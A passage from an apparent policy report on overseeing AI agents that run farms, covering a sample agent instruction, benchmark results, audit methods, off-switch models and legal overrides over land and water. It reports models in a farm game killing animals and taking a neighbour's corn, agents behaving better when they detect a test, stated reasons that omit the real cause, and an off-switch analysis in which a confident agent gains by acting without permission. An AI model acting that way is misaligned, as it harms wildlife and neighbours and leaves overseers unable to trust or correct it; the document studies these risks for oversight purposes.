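euros. If it asks, it improves the patch nine times out of ten, for an expected 108 euros, less perhaps 3 for the farmer's time. Asking is worth 15 euros even to an agent that cares only about the farmer. A loyal agent should therefore often ask too, since the owner's interests include more than the owner's instructions.

A farmer who is asked "Patch 14 is underperforming. Correct it for a gain of €120?" will usually say yes, but the question leaves out the skylarks. The agent should mention them in the same sentence as the money. If the farmer still wants the wheat, an agent that refused would be claiming an authority nobody gave it. Anyone who thinks farmers should not be able to make that choice needs a law, or a payment for keeping the patch.

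When the agent has no time to ask the farmer, restraint is the better fallback, as long as the agent reports what it did and what that cost. The farmer can then object before a few well-meant detours become a regular expense.

### A short instruction for a farm agent

An owner could put these defaults into the system prompt in a few lines:

> Run this farm for profit over the next ten years, within the law. I judge your work by profit and by how you treat animals, wild or farmed, and the land and water around us. If an animal or an active nest is in a machine's path, stop or go round. You may spend up to €20 each time without asking; if going round would cost more, stop and call me. Get my approval before you drain, plough, reseed or add fertiliser to a thin, wet or uncropped patch where wildlife is on record, or which nobody has surveyed in the past two years. Before each sowing season,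 send me one list of the patches you want to change, with the expected profit and what lives there. If I do not answer, leave the patch as it is. If I approve something lawful, do it. Record every animal hit, every detour and every change to a patch.

The second sentence has the best evidence. In *HarvestBench*, telling Sonnet 5 and Haiku that the treatment of animals affected their score cut their kill rates to below 1%, even with the four bullets about controls still in the prompt. The words "wild or farmed" address the gap that all nine models showed. Writing the rules as operating instructions, instead of adding a line about morality at the end, is an untested guess based on Gemini's tendency to follow the manual.

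The €20 allowance should leave the model less room to weigh each animal against the cost of swerving, as Sonnet 5 appeared to do when that cost rose. The allowance still puts a price on the first part of a detour, but beyond that the tractor waits for a person. Under the third rule, silence does not count as permission. The owner should likewise program the tractor to stop if the model returns nothing.

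The instruction would do much less to protect the stream. It mentions water, but the morality briefing in the game also covered theft, and the models kept taking the neighbour's corn. A damage price or a nitrogen limit in the planning software would be a better safeguard, because it would apply to every dose whether or not the model accounted for the stream.

There is also no evidence that a model would keep to such rules for a whole season. Each decision in *HarvestBench* went to a fresh copy of the model, whereas a farm agent might work through months of messages, repairs and weather warnings. An update to the operator's part of the prompt could change the model's behaviour as sharply as the "Controls" section did, so the owner would need to repeat any tests after each update. The tractor's controller can block entry to patches already on the wildlife map without the farmer's code, so the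 written instruction has to protect only unmapped nests.

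## Auditing the agent's decisions and their ecological results

After writing an instruction, setting a damage price or marking a patch on the tractor's map, an owner still has to check whether the agent behaves as intended. The owner can test the agent on invented jobs before using it, keep a log of its decisions during the season, and afterwards compare the wildlife, soil and water on the land it manages with those elsewhere. The tests and the log are inexpensive, but only the field comparison can show whether the land is in better condition, and hardly any farm could carry one out alone.

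### Scenario tests before use

For a scenario test, an auditor writes pairs of farm jobs that match in every detail except the ecological stake. In one version, a survey map might show lapwings breeding in a wet corner that the agent could drain, while in the other it shows none. The soil, weather, grain price and length of the text stay the same, so a consistent difference in the agent's choices must come from the lapwings.

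Suppose an auditor runs 200 such pairs. The agent drains the corner in both versions of 90 pairs and in neither version of 50. In another 50 pairs it drains only when there are no lapwings, and in the last 10 it drains only when there are. If the survey made no difference, those last 60 pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 50 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. So the agent takes account of lapwings. But it still drains 100 of the 200 corners where lapwings are on record, and if the owner had told it to ask first, all 100 are failures.

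The auditor can also keep the lapwings in both versions and change only the profit from draining, much as Brazilek and colleagues varied the fuel cost of a detour. If the agent leaves the corner alone when draining would earn €200 a year but drains it for €400, it values the lapwings at somewhere between the two, and the owner can decide whether that is too little. The test is worth repeating with a stake that isn't an animal, such as nitrate reaching a well, because an agent that protects birds may not protect water.

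An agent that takes no forbidden action in 300 test jobs could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. At that rate, it would make about 20 mistakes in a season of 2,000 similar decisions. Models can also often detect a test and may behave better during one, so last season's real jobs, with one fact changed, make better tests than obviously invented jobs. An auditor can rerun them overnight whenever the vendor updates the software.

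### A log during use

A useful log records more than what the agent did. This is an invented entry for one nitrogen decision:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options considered | 40 kg per hectare today; 60 kg today; 40 kg after the rain |
| Data seen | Soil nitrate from 3 April; forecast of 25 mm of rain; nothing from the drain sensor since 28 March |
| Rule applied | No nitrogen within 48 hours before heavy rain |
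| Choice | 40 kg on 9 April |
| Reason given | Rain would wash the nitrogen into the drain |
| What the spreader recorded | 43 kg on 9 April |
| Software | Model version and full prompt |

The missing reading from the drain sensor may be the most important item in the entry, because the agent decided without knowing how much nitrate was already leaving the field. The spreader's record also matters because it differs from the plan by 3 kg. The agent and its vendor should be able to add entries but not change old ones.

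Auditors should trust the agent's stated reason for a decision less than the rest of its record. A language model explains a choice by producing plausible text, which may not describe what determined the choice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checking whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but a farm agent could make the same kind of omission. For example, it might choose a fertiliser because the vendor's catalogue lists it first, but give soil conditions as its reason.

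An agent's stated reasons can also be inconsistent. In HarvestBench, GPT-5.6 Terra called some hay bales "safe to flatten" and steered round others to avoid damaging them. People misreport their reasons as well, so a farm manager's diary deserves similar caution. But an auditor can replay a software agent's decision, unlike a person's. If the agent's stated reason for waiting was rain, the auditor can remove the rain from the forecast and rerun the job several times. If the agent still waits, the rain probably wasn't the reason. This works only if the vendor has kept the exact version of the model that made the decision.

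The agent can't log an option it never thought of. If every entry compares 40 kg with 60 kg, an auditor should ask why 20 kg was never listed.

### Comparing fields afterwards

A field comparison measures an ecological good before and after the agent takes over, both on land the agent manages and on similar land it doesn't. With $M$ as the average count on managed fields and $C$ as the average on the others, which serve as controls, the estimated effect is

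$$(M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose surveyors find an average of 40 bumblebees along managed field margins in the year before the agent arrives and 32 in the year after. If the average on control margins fell from 40 to 26 in the same cold spring, the agent's estimated effect is a gain of six bumblebees. Looking only at the managed margins would make the agent appear to have caused a loss of eight.

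Counts vary so much between fields that a comparison like this needs a lot of them. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between fields and $\delta$ is the difference the auditor wants to detect, both as a share of the average count, each group needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

fields. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If counts vary by 50% between fields, detecting a difference of 20% takes $2 \times 7.84 \times 6.25 = 98$ fields per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting 10% takes 392.

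If a farm put the agent in charge of ten of its 20 fields, it could reliably detect only changes of about 63% or more. It would miss the loss of half its bumblebees roughly four times in ten. These figures are optimistic, because bees and birds move between fields, so the agent's decisions would also affect the control fields.

Counts from before the agent arrived can reduce the number of fields needed, as long as fields with high counts tend to keep them. If the correlation between fields' earlier and final counts is 0.7, comparing changes instead of final counts means each group needs 59 fields instead of 98. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier count adds more noise than it removes.

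The practical solution is to pool many farms. For a sense of scale, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on pollinators requires EU countries to survey a combined total of at least 1,820 randomly chosen sites, at an estimated cost of €11.9 million a year, or about €6,500 per site. Each site is a square of 400 hectares. Every month in the flying season, a surveyor makes three one-hour walks along one kilometre of the site, one for bees, one for hoverflies, and one for butterflies and day-flying moths, and sets two light traps for night-flying moths. This provides adequate abundance data for only 30% of the species. The Commission found that the number of sites a country needs depends mainly on how varied its species and land cover are, and little on its size. Likewise, a small farm can't manage with a few surveyed fields just because it is small.

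### How similar audits have performed

Forest certification is the closest large-scale precedent. An auditor visits a forest, checks its management against a standard, and lets the owner sell the timber with a label. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs the best-known scheme. Researchers have compared certified forests with uncertified ones and found conflicting results.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
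|---|---|---|
| Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), Mexico | Matched certified and uncertified forests, before and after | No detectable effect on deforestation |
| Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), Indonesia | Matched villages in logging areas, 2000 and 2008 | Deforestation 5 percentage points lower, but more gaps inside the forest |
| Villalobos, Coria and Nordén (2018), Sweden | Small private owners, using forest inventory data | No improvement in any of three environmental measures |
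| Zwerts and colleagues (2024), Gabon and Republic of Congo | Camera traps in seven certified and seven uncertified logging areas | Mammals over 100 kg appeared 2.7 times as often in certified areas |

The African result is the most encouraging, and it concerns animals rather than forest cover. It is plausible because FSC rules there require companies to close old logging roads and control hunting. But Joeri Zwerts and colleagues had no counts from before certification, so the certified areas may have had more elephants and gorillas to begin with. The Swedish result is probably more relevant to a European forest agent. Laura Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the standard was too weak and its enforcement too lax to change what the owners did. An agent could pass an audit against that standard without improving the forest.

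Governments can also pay for an ecological result directly, without checking how people achieved it. Sweden pays Sami reindeer herders for each wolverine litter that officials document, even though wolverines kill reindeer. Jens Persson, Geir Rune Rauset and Guillaume Chapron (2015) found that the wolverine population more than doubled in about a decade, and they credit the payments mainly with protecting adult females. There was no comparable region without payments, so other kinds of protection may have contributed. Results on farms have been weaker. Dutch farmers received money for each clutch of wading-bird eggs, but Jort Verhulst, David Kleijn and Frank Berendse (2007) found that fields with only this payment did not have more breeding birds than conventional fields. One likely reason is that a clutch is only an indicator. Chicks still need wet ground and insects after they hatch, and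 farmers earned nothing for providing those.

Since February 2024, England's biodiversity net gain policy has required most new building projects to leave habitats worth at least 10% more than before and to maintain that gain for 30 years. Ecologists calculate the worth in units, which are roughly the area multiplied by scores for habitat type and condition. Two hectares of ordinary grassland in poor condition count as $2 \times 4 \times 1 = 8$ units. One hectare in good condition counts as $1 \times 4 \times 3 = 12$, before deductions for delay and the risk of failure. The builder can therefore cover half the grassland and still report a gain, as long as the other half improves.

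Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021) studied six English councils that had adopted the approach early. The projects promised more units overall but reduced the area of habitat outside built-up land by 34%. About 95% of the promised units were on or beside the building sites, where councils had little means of checking them over the following decades. In 2024, University of Sheffield researchers commissioned by the campaign group Wild Justice visited 42 housing estates and found only 53% of the ecological features that developers had promised, or 34% excluding newly planted trees. The estates predated the compulsory policy, so the survey doesn't show how well that policy works now, but it does show that an approved plan is poor evidence of what is on the ground. An agent's log is poor evidence for the same reason, since it may record a flower margin as sown where the strip is bare.

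### What EU law already measures

The European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation took effect in August 2024, and the EU's *Soil Monitoring Law* (2025) followed in December 2025. Together with the pollinator rules and satellite checks of farm subsidies, these laws will produce much of the data needed to audit farm agents.

| Rule | What governments must measure | Scale | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
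| Nature Restoration Regulation | Farmland birds, and two out of grassland butterflies, soil carbon and landscape features such as hedges | Country | Monitoring since August 2024 |
| Pollinator rules | Wild bees, hoverflies, butterflies and larger moths | Country, with farmland separate | Surveys must start by 16 December 2026 |
| Soil Monitoring Law | Soil carbon, erosion, compaction, pollutants and soil life | Areas of similar soil and land use | National laws due by December 2028, first measurements by December 2030 |
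| Satellite checks of subsidies | Whether farmers grew, mowed or ploughed as they declared | Individual field | Compulsory since 2023 |

Under the restoration rules, governments must take measures that aim to raise the farmland bird index by 5 or 10% by 2030, depending on how far the birds have already declined. They must also aim for rising trends in two of the three other farmland indicators, so a country could comply while its butterflies declined. For forests, they must achieve a rising trend in woodland birds and in six of seven indicators, which include standing and fallen dead wood. None of these targets applies to an individual farm or its software.

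The regulation has also run into delays. Governments had to submit draft restoration plans by 1 September 2026. The European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026) presented this as a milestone, but only Austria and six other countries had submitted drafts by the following day, according to News.at's *Renaturierung* (2026). The Commission expected many more after the summer break and said it did not aim to take governments to court. In December 2025, environmental groups had protested in EEB's *Strong concerns on increasing pressure to include EU Nature Restoration Regulation* (2025) against pressure to add the regulation to a package of changes to environmental law. The September deadline stayed in place despite this pressure. The deadline for starting the pollinator surveys is in December, according to CETAF, a network of European natural history collections.

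The soil law's sampling rules are useful for an audit, although the law doesn't oblige any government to make its soils healthy. Governments must choose sampling points at random within each type of soil and land use, keep the sampling error to at most 5%, and repeat the measurements every six years. They need to test for the DNA of fungi and bacteria at only 5% of the points. They must also store a representative set of samples for at least two six-year cycles. An auditor with access to these samples could send old and new soil to the same laboratory on the same day, which would remove the differences between laboratories that make soil carbon easy to misreport.

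Before 2023, inspectors typically visited about 5% of the farms that claimed subsidies, whereas the satellite system checks all the declared land throughout the season. It can confirm that an agent left a meadow unmown until July, but it can't detect whether anything nested there.

These programmes could be used to audit agents if somebody recorded which farms use which agent, but none of the four rules requires such a register. Suppose 700 of the pollinator sites are mainly farmland and agents run a tenth of them. The 70 sites with agents and 630 without would give the same precision as two groups of 126, which is enough to detect a 20% difference by the earlier formula. A 400-hectare square usually covers several farms, and farmers who buy an agent may differ from those who don't, which complicates the comparison. But the extra cost would be small, because governments will be paying for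 the surveys anyway.

### Who audits, who pays and who holds the data

The vendor is in the best position to audit its agent but has the strongest reason to find nothing wrong. It holds the logs from every farm, keeps the old versions of the model and can test the agent on any scenario. But it loses sales if the agent turns out to harm wildlife, and if it also sells fertiliser, it may lose money when the agent recommends less. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

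Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. They gave some of the factories an auditor chosen at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The independently paid auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

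A similar fund for farm agents needn't be expensive. Suppose a survey costs €1,000 per field. Surveying two groups of 98 fields before and after would cost €392,000, or about €78 per farm if 5,000 farms use the agent. A public body could collect the money as a levy on vendors and choose the auditors. Vendors would pass the cost on to farmers, but the town downstream benefits too, so there is a good case for taxpayers to contribute.

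The auditor also needs the data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected machines, such as tractors, obtain the data those machines generate and share it with others. The Act generally excludes information that a company derives from the raw data. A farmer could therefore give an auditor the spreader's record, but might have no right to the agent's forecasts or the options it rejected. The farmer's contract with the vendor should grant access to those and let an auditor replay old decisions. To protect its trade secrets, the vendor can run the auditor's scenarios on its own computers, as long as it doesn't see them in advance, when it could tune the agent to pass.

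Farmers have good reasons to keep their records private. A landlord who saw the yields might raise the rent, and a map of rare nests could attract egg thieves. When the European Commission consulted on the pollinator rules, associations of farmers and forest owners raised concerns about access to private land and harm from publishing the survey locations. The final rules still make the list of sites public and keep the sites fixed until 2030. Fixed sites make trends easier to measure, but an auditor of farm agents should keep some locations secret so that a vendor can't treat only the known sites gently.

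Too much secrecy would make the results impossible to check. Schievano, Bosco and colleagues, in *The quality of meta-analyses in agricultural sustainability has been increasing*, reviewed 570 studies that pooled evidence on farming practices. Only 37% made the underlying data accessible, and only 32% tested whether unfavourable results were missing from the literature. Of 54 available datasets sampled, fewer than a fifth gave the experiments' coordinates. Without locations, auditors cannot match a managed field with a control on similar soil. A university or statistics office could hold the exact locations and let approved auditors use them on site. It could then publish results for each agent without naming farms.

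### Trial farms before wide release

If a vendor sends a new agent to all its customers in the same week, there will be no similar farms without the agent to compare them with. It would be better to start with a few dozen volunteer farms and choose at random which get the agent now and which get it two or three years later. The trial has to randomize whole farms because the agent plans whole farms. Fields on the same farm also tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more fields. With five surveyed fields per farm and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 98 fields per group become 137, which would require 28 farms per group, or 56 in all.

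Researchers did something comparable in the British trials of herbicide-tolerant crops. They took about 60 to 70 fields of each crop and sowed half of each field with the new variety and half with a conventional one. In 2004, the year after the results came out, the government decided to oppose commercial growing of the beet and oilseed rape and to accept the maize only with conditions. The trials affected the decision because they came before the crops were in general use.

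Vendors can reasonably object that a three-year trial would delay useful products and test a version that is obsolete by the end. The English wheat planner applied a fifth less nitrogen than standard practice, so holding back such a tool for three years would harm streams. Whether a trial is required should therefore depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Scenario tests and a log are probably enough for software that only adjusts fertiliser within a fixed limit. An agent that may drain wet ground, plough old grassland or fell mature trees should go through a field trial first, and each update should at least go through the scenario tests again.

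A trial of a few years would still miss slow damage, such as the soil decline that Plochmann described under spruce in Germany. Auditors of a forest agent can't wait for the next generation of trees, so they would have to record what the agent leaves behind after each felling, such as hollow trees, dead wood and undisturbed soil.

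## Who can stop or overrule the agent

An audit that finds too much nitrate or too few lapwings changes nothing unless someone can act on it. A person overrides the agent when they stop it, cancel one of its decisions or change its objective. A farmer can usually do at least the first two, but most other people the farm affects can do none of them without going to court.

### Three overrides on three time scales

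| Override | Example | Time available | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine | A sprayer is heading for a beehive | Seconds | A button within reach or a remote stop |
| Cancel a planned action | The agent has scheduled fertiliser before a storm, or a new drain | Days for fertiliser, months for a drain | Notice of the plan and the power to hold it |
| Change the objective | The agent's formula leaves out leaching | Until the agent makes next season's plan | Access to the settings and a say in them |

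A sprayer with a 36-metre boom, driving at 15 km/h, treats about 150 square metres every second. If someone who sees a problem has to phone the owner to get the sprayer stopped, and the call takes a minute, it sprays another 0.9 hectares. Anyone close enough to see the danger should therefore be able to stop the sprayer before explaining why.

A contractor may lay drainage pipes in a few days, but the agent will have planned them months earlier, and they will carry water for decades. A stop button is little help if the plan is wrong, because the digger will be working as intended.

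Cancelling a plan does not change the agent's objective. If a farmer refuses a nitrogen dose, the agent will probably propose a similar one the following week, so a farmer who keeps refusing the same kind of proposal should change the objective. The benefit may come long after the change, since nitrate can take decades to reach a deep well.

### Why an agent would let its owner stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for that person, but it is uncertain what that is.

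Suppose a farm agent plans to reseed an old paddock. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 100 to the farmer and a 20% chance that it costs the farmer 150, because the family loves the flowers there. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 150 = 50$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the farmer allows the good outcome and stops the bad one, which is worth 80. With $U$ as the action's value to the person, the gain from waiting is

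$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

In this example, the agent's gain from letting the person decide is 30, the smaller of 80 and 30. The gain is never negative if the person decides sensibly, but it falls to zero as the agent becomes certain. A very confident agent therefore has little reason to keep its off switch working.

The agent has even less reason to wait for approval if the farmer makes mistakes. If the farmer gives the right answer only 70% of the time, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 80 - 0.3 \times 30 = 47$, and the agent does better by reseeding without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Such an agent would have similarly little reason to defer to a farmer who approves requests without reading them. A stop that works whatever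 the agent calculates is safer.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent and a person each know something the other doesn't, and the agent can do better by sometimes acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose only the agent knows whether a sprayer holds a mild or a harsh insecticide, and only the farmer knows whether a neighbour has put beehives beside the field. All four combinations are equally likely, and the farmer must pay for any dead bees.

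| Value to the farmer | No hives | Hives |
|---|---|---|
| Mild insecticide | 3 | 1 |
| Harsh insecticide | 4 | −6 |

If the agent always asks before spraying but doesn't name the product, the farmer refuses whenever there are hives, and the average result is 1.75. If the agent sprays the mild product without asking and asks only about the harsh one, the average rises to 2. The farmer can also get 2 while requiring approval for every spray, as long as the agent names the product. An agent that requests approval should therefore share what it knows, so that its owner can keep control without getting a worse average result.

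None of this protects the town. If extra nitrogen earns the farmer 100 and costs the town 300, a farmer who thinks only of the farm will allow it, and the agent in the model will have done its job. Giving the town an off switch wouldn't make the agent respect the town's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent gains by waiting for a person's decision only if that decision depends on the value the agent is trying to increase. The agent would learn nothing about the farmer's interests from the town's objection, so it would treat the objection as an interruption to avoid. Their paper leaves the case of a second person to future work. Until someone solves it, any power the town has must come from law and from controls that the agent can't alter.

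### Owners who cannot change the software

An owner also needs access to the machine's electronic systems. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and several states sued Deere, which made the only software that could perform every electronic repair on its equipment and supplied it only to its dealers. Under a settlement announced on 8 July 2026, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers, on fair terms, for ten years. They will be able to clear fault codes, reprogram electronic parts and restart a tractor that has shut itself down over emissions. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that the tools for working offline are due by the end of 2026 and that the settlement still needed court approval when it was announced.

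The deal looks stronger than Deere's earlier settlement with a group of farmers. 404 Media reports that that $99 million settlement came to roughly $395 per farmer after legal fees, and quotes a repair campaigner who called its repair provisions inadequate.

However, the right to repair a machine is narrower than the right to overrule it. For future tools, the FTC settlement covers whatever a machine needs to be fully functional, and a planner that applies too much nitrogen is still fully functional. A farmer could repair a stalled tractor and still have no way to make the planner put a price on leaching damage or to see which options it rejected.

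Manufacturers have a good reason to lock some settings, since a farmer in a hurry might switch off the sensors that detect people. They could lock the safety software and leave the farming settings open, including the dose limits, the objective and the map of protected patches. The owner should also be able to turn the planner off and still use the tractor.

A landowner who rents out the farm can overrule the agent only indirectly, mainly through the lease. About two-fifths of US farmland is rented. Many leases already require the landowner's consent for lasting changes such as drains. They could also require the tenant to disclose the agent's objective and to ask before changing it, because an objective of maximising profit over a three-year lease gives no weight to the condition of the soil afterwards.

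Members of the public seem to worry about this loss of control too. *You're opening Pandora's Box* (Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 online groups in which 67 Australians discussed imagined, fully automated fruit and poultry farms. In a poll afterwards, 64% agreed that fully automated fruit and vegetable growing was justified on sustainability grounds, and 52% that it was justified as a business measure. Only 43% thought it appropriate to favour bigger automated farms for profit, resource savings and cheaper food.

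Most participants distrusted the companies' motives, and many disliked the idea of operators overseas making a farm's decisions. One said that a farmer who rents machines is "beholden to them and whatever they charge". Another thought a technician in Los Angeles could hardly care for the land as farmers do. The sample was small and the poll didn't ask who should hold an override, but these complaints would apply even to an agent that farmed well. Participants also expected companies to automate farming whatever the public thought, and people who expect that are unlikely to look for a formal way to object.

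### Farm workers and the stop button

Workers have the clearest right to the first kind of override. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety rules for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. With few exceptions, it requires machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Operators must also be able to stop pesticide spraying immediately.

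The regulation provides for a remote supervisor who can stop a driverless machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisory link permits nothing else, so the supervisor can't use it to change the dose. The machine must not run if the link is inactive.

The regulation does much less to protect the land. Its environmental requirements apply only to machines that spread pesticides, which must limit drift. Driverless machines must work in a fenced zone or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that could endanger them or the machine, but they don't have to detect a skylark's nest. Some machines must keep a record of their safety decisions for a year, but only so that a national authority can check compliance. The regulation doesn't entitle a neighbour to see that record to find out why a sprayer crossed the hedge. It covers machinery mounted on farm tractors, but the tractors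 themselves fall under separate EU rules.

California gives workers more say over whether driverless machines run at all. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes a state rule requiring an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment. The operator may stand beside a machine moving at no more than 2 mph if they stay within ten feet of the controls. Agri-Pulse reports that the state regulator allows driverless tractors only where no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields.

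The state's safety standards board has twice refused to relax the rule. When it rejected the second petition, in 2022, members criticised a year-long tractor trial for leaving out farmworkers' representatives, as Agri-Pulse reported. The board later set up a committee that included unions and manufacturers. According to the wine growers' former representative, the unions asked for safety data from Californian farms, but the rule forbids the kind of operation needed to collect it. The committee last met in August 2025, and a year later the board had still not proposed a new rule.

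The unions are right to want evidence before people work beside these machines. But the delay has drawbacks, because some driverless machines replace worse methods. In a vineyard near Hopland, small robots treat mildew at night with ultraviolet light instead of sulphur, while a person in the field controls them. The rule also pushes fully driverless machines into fields with no workers, where nobody is present to notice a nest and press stop.

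### Des Moines and the fields upstream

A neighbour whose garden catches drifting spray can sue for nuisance, but only after the harm is done, and every US state has a right-to-farm law that limits such suits. Suing is even harder for a town downstream, because its pollution comes from thousands of fields.

Central Iowa Water Works supplies more than 600,000 people in and around Des Moines, largely from two rivers whose catchments are about 80% farmland. In 2025 both rivers contained so much nitrate that the utility banned lawn watering from 12 June to 21 July. Iowa Public Radio (2025) reports that the ban cut demand by more than 30%, which gave the utility enough capacity to treat the water and stay within the federal limit of 10 milligrams per litre.

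The problem returned the next year. Central Iowa Water Works' *Why has CIWW implemented a lawn watering ban?* (2026) reports that the Raccoon River exceeded 10 milligrams on 136 of the 159 days through 8 June 2026. The utility had run its nitrate removal plant for 193 days by the time it shut the plant down on 23 July (Central Iowa Water Works, 2026).

There is strong evidence that farming is the main source of the nitrate. A report for Polk County, which includes Des Moines, linked 80% of the nitrate in the rivers to farming (Axios, *80% of Des Moines river nitrates linked to farming*, 2025). Developed land and sewage works contributed only about 2% of the nitrogen (Iowa Public Radio, 2025). But the utility has no authority over farmland.

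In 2015 Des Moines Water Works, the city's utility, sued the drainage districts, public bodies that maintain shared drains and ditches, in three upstream counties. US law exempts most farm runoff from pollution permits, but the utility argued that water from the districts' drains should need them. It also asked for the cost of removing the nitrate. In January 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court held in *Board of Water Works Trustees of the City of Des Moines* that the districts were immune from claims for damages and from nearly all court orders.

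A federal court then dismissed the whole case in March. Tidgren (2017), in *Why a Federal Court Dismissed the DMWW Lawsuit*, explains that a court could make a district mend a broken drain, but a district has no power to tell farmers how to farm. Even if the utility had won, the districts couldn't have reduced the nitrate. The case had taken two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the court had not considered whether the drains polluted the river. The judges referred the utility to the legislature, and the utility didn't appeal.

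Legislation has been slow to follow. During the 2025 ban, Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, said that "regulation is hardly ever the answer", according to The Gazette. She objected that rules stifle innovation, and a rule that prescribed one method for every field might well do so. But opinion is shifting. *A Water Crisis Has The ‘Poster Boys’ of Iowa Farming Ready* (Beamer, 2026) reports that some of the state's best-known conservation farmers now want to discuss regulation, because more than a decade of voluntary programmes hasn't achieved enough. CBS News' *Water and cancer, once taboo in Iowa politics* reports that candidates in both parties were campaigning on water quality by the summer of 2026.

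The federal limit on nitrate in drinking water binds the water supplier, whoever applied the nitrogen, so it puts no duty on an agent that manages the fields. Iowa had 36 violations in 2025, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025* (2026). In November 2026 health and environmental groups asked the federal government to cut the limit from 10 milligrams per litre to 1 (Cramer, *Coalition of environmental groups petition EPA to lower the legal limit*, 2026). A lower limit might protect people who drink the water, but it would also require Des Moines to remove far more nitrate without giving it any say over the fields. Balinese farmers, by contrast, could agree on a planting calendar with their upstream neighbours at the water temples.

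Farm agents could make it easier to give the city a say, since an agent's nitrogen plan is available before anyone spreads fertilizer. The city's water utility could see the plans for its catchment in March instead of measuring the results in June. Cancelling individual doses would help only a little, however, because much of the nitrate that rain washes out has built up in the soil over earlier seasons. The city needs influence over the agents' objective, for example through a price on nitrate damage or a leaching limit that applies to every farm upstream. If a few vendors supplied most of the software, a state could require them to add the price or limit to a few programs, though it would still have to check what the farms actually spread.

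### A river with two guardians

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled long-standing claims by Māori communities and made the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of the two people who act for it, and the government nominates the other.

The guardians can join official proceedings that affect the river. Officials who make decisions under certain laws must recognise the river's status and state in writing how they did so. But the Act doesn't change existing property and water rights. Nobody needs the guardians' consent to take water from the river, dam it or discharge into it, although a council may treat them as an affected party when someone applies for a permit. Using the riverbed may require their consent. If a farm agent planned to discharge nitrate into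 a tributary, the guardians could argue against a permit but couldn't refuse it.

The guardians' first tests were small, and the NZ Herald reports that they concerned the removal of power lines over the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. A group with seats for iwi, councils, farming, tourism and a power company has since agreed a strategy for the river, and the Whanganui Chronicle reports that one of its main aims was to secure government money. A hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the upper reaches since the 1970s, which The Revelator says weakens the river's ability to flush itself clean. The Act preserved existing permits, so the guardians couldn't simply end the diversion.

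The World Future Council gave the Act its 2025 Global Impact Award as a model law (Ellis, 2025, *Te Awa Tupua Act honoured as world-leading law for nature*). The Act's design makes officials explain themselves to someone with a duty to the river, so praise for the design is reasonable. To find out whether the river has become healthier, researchers would need to compare its nitrate, sediment and fish with those of similar rivers before and after 2017.

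Indigenous communities elsewhere often have less power to stop the agent. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on governments to seek their free, prior and informed consent to projects on their lands, but it doesn't bind a farmer or a software company. People not yet born depend entirely on others to object for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can make recommendations to public bodies and require them to publish a response, but the scheme doesn't cover private farms. Public agencies can usually prosecute wildlife offences after they happen, but can't delay a lawful plan while somebody surveys the site.

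A guardian for a farm's wildlife would also have to decide on its behalf which species to favour. For example, rewetting a field might help lapwings but drive out skylarks. The guardian therefore needs published priorities, or the job will just transfer the farmer's discretion to someone else.

### Objections without a veto

Giving everyone a veto would block too many of the agent's plans. Ten parties who each independently object to 5% of plans would together block $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Most affected parties need something weaker: notice of a plan, a temporary hold that expires by itself, a reasoned answer from a named person, and an appeal. The periods below are judgements, and the last row uses the earlier classes for how long a change takes to reverse.

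| Who | What they could stop or hold | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Any machine or plan | Indefinitely |
| Landowner | Drains, hedge removal and other lasting changes | As the lease provides |
| Farm worker | Any nearby machine that seems dangerous, without penalty for an honest mistake | Until someone has checked it |
| Neighbour | Spraying beside a home or beehives | Two days |
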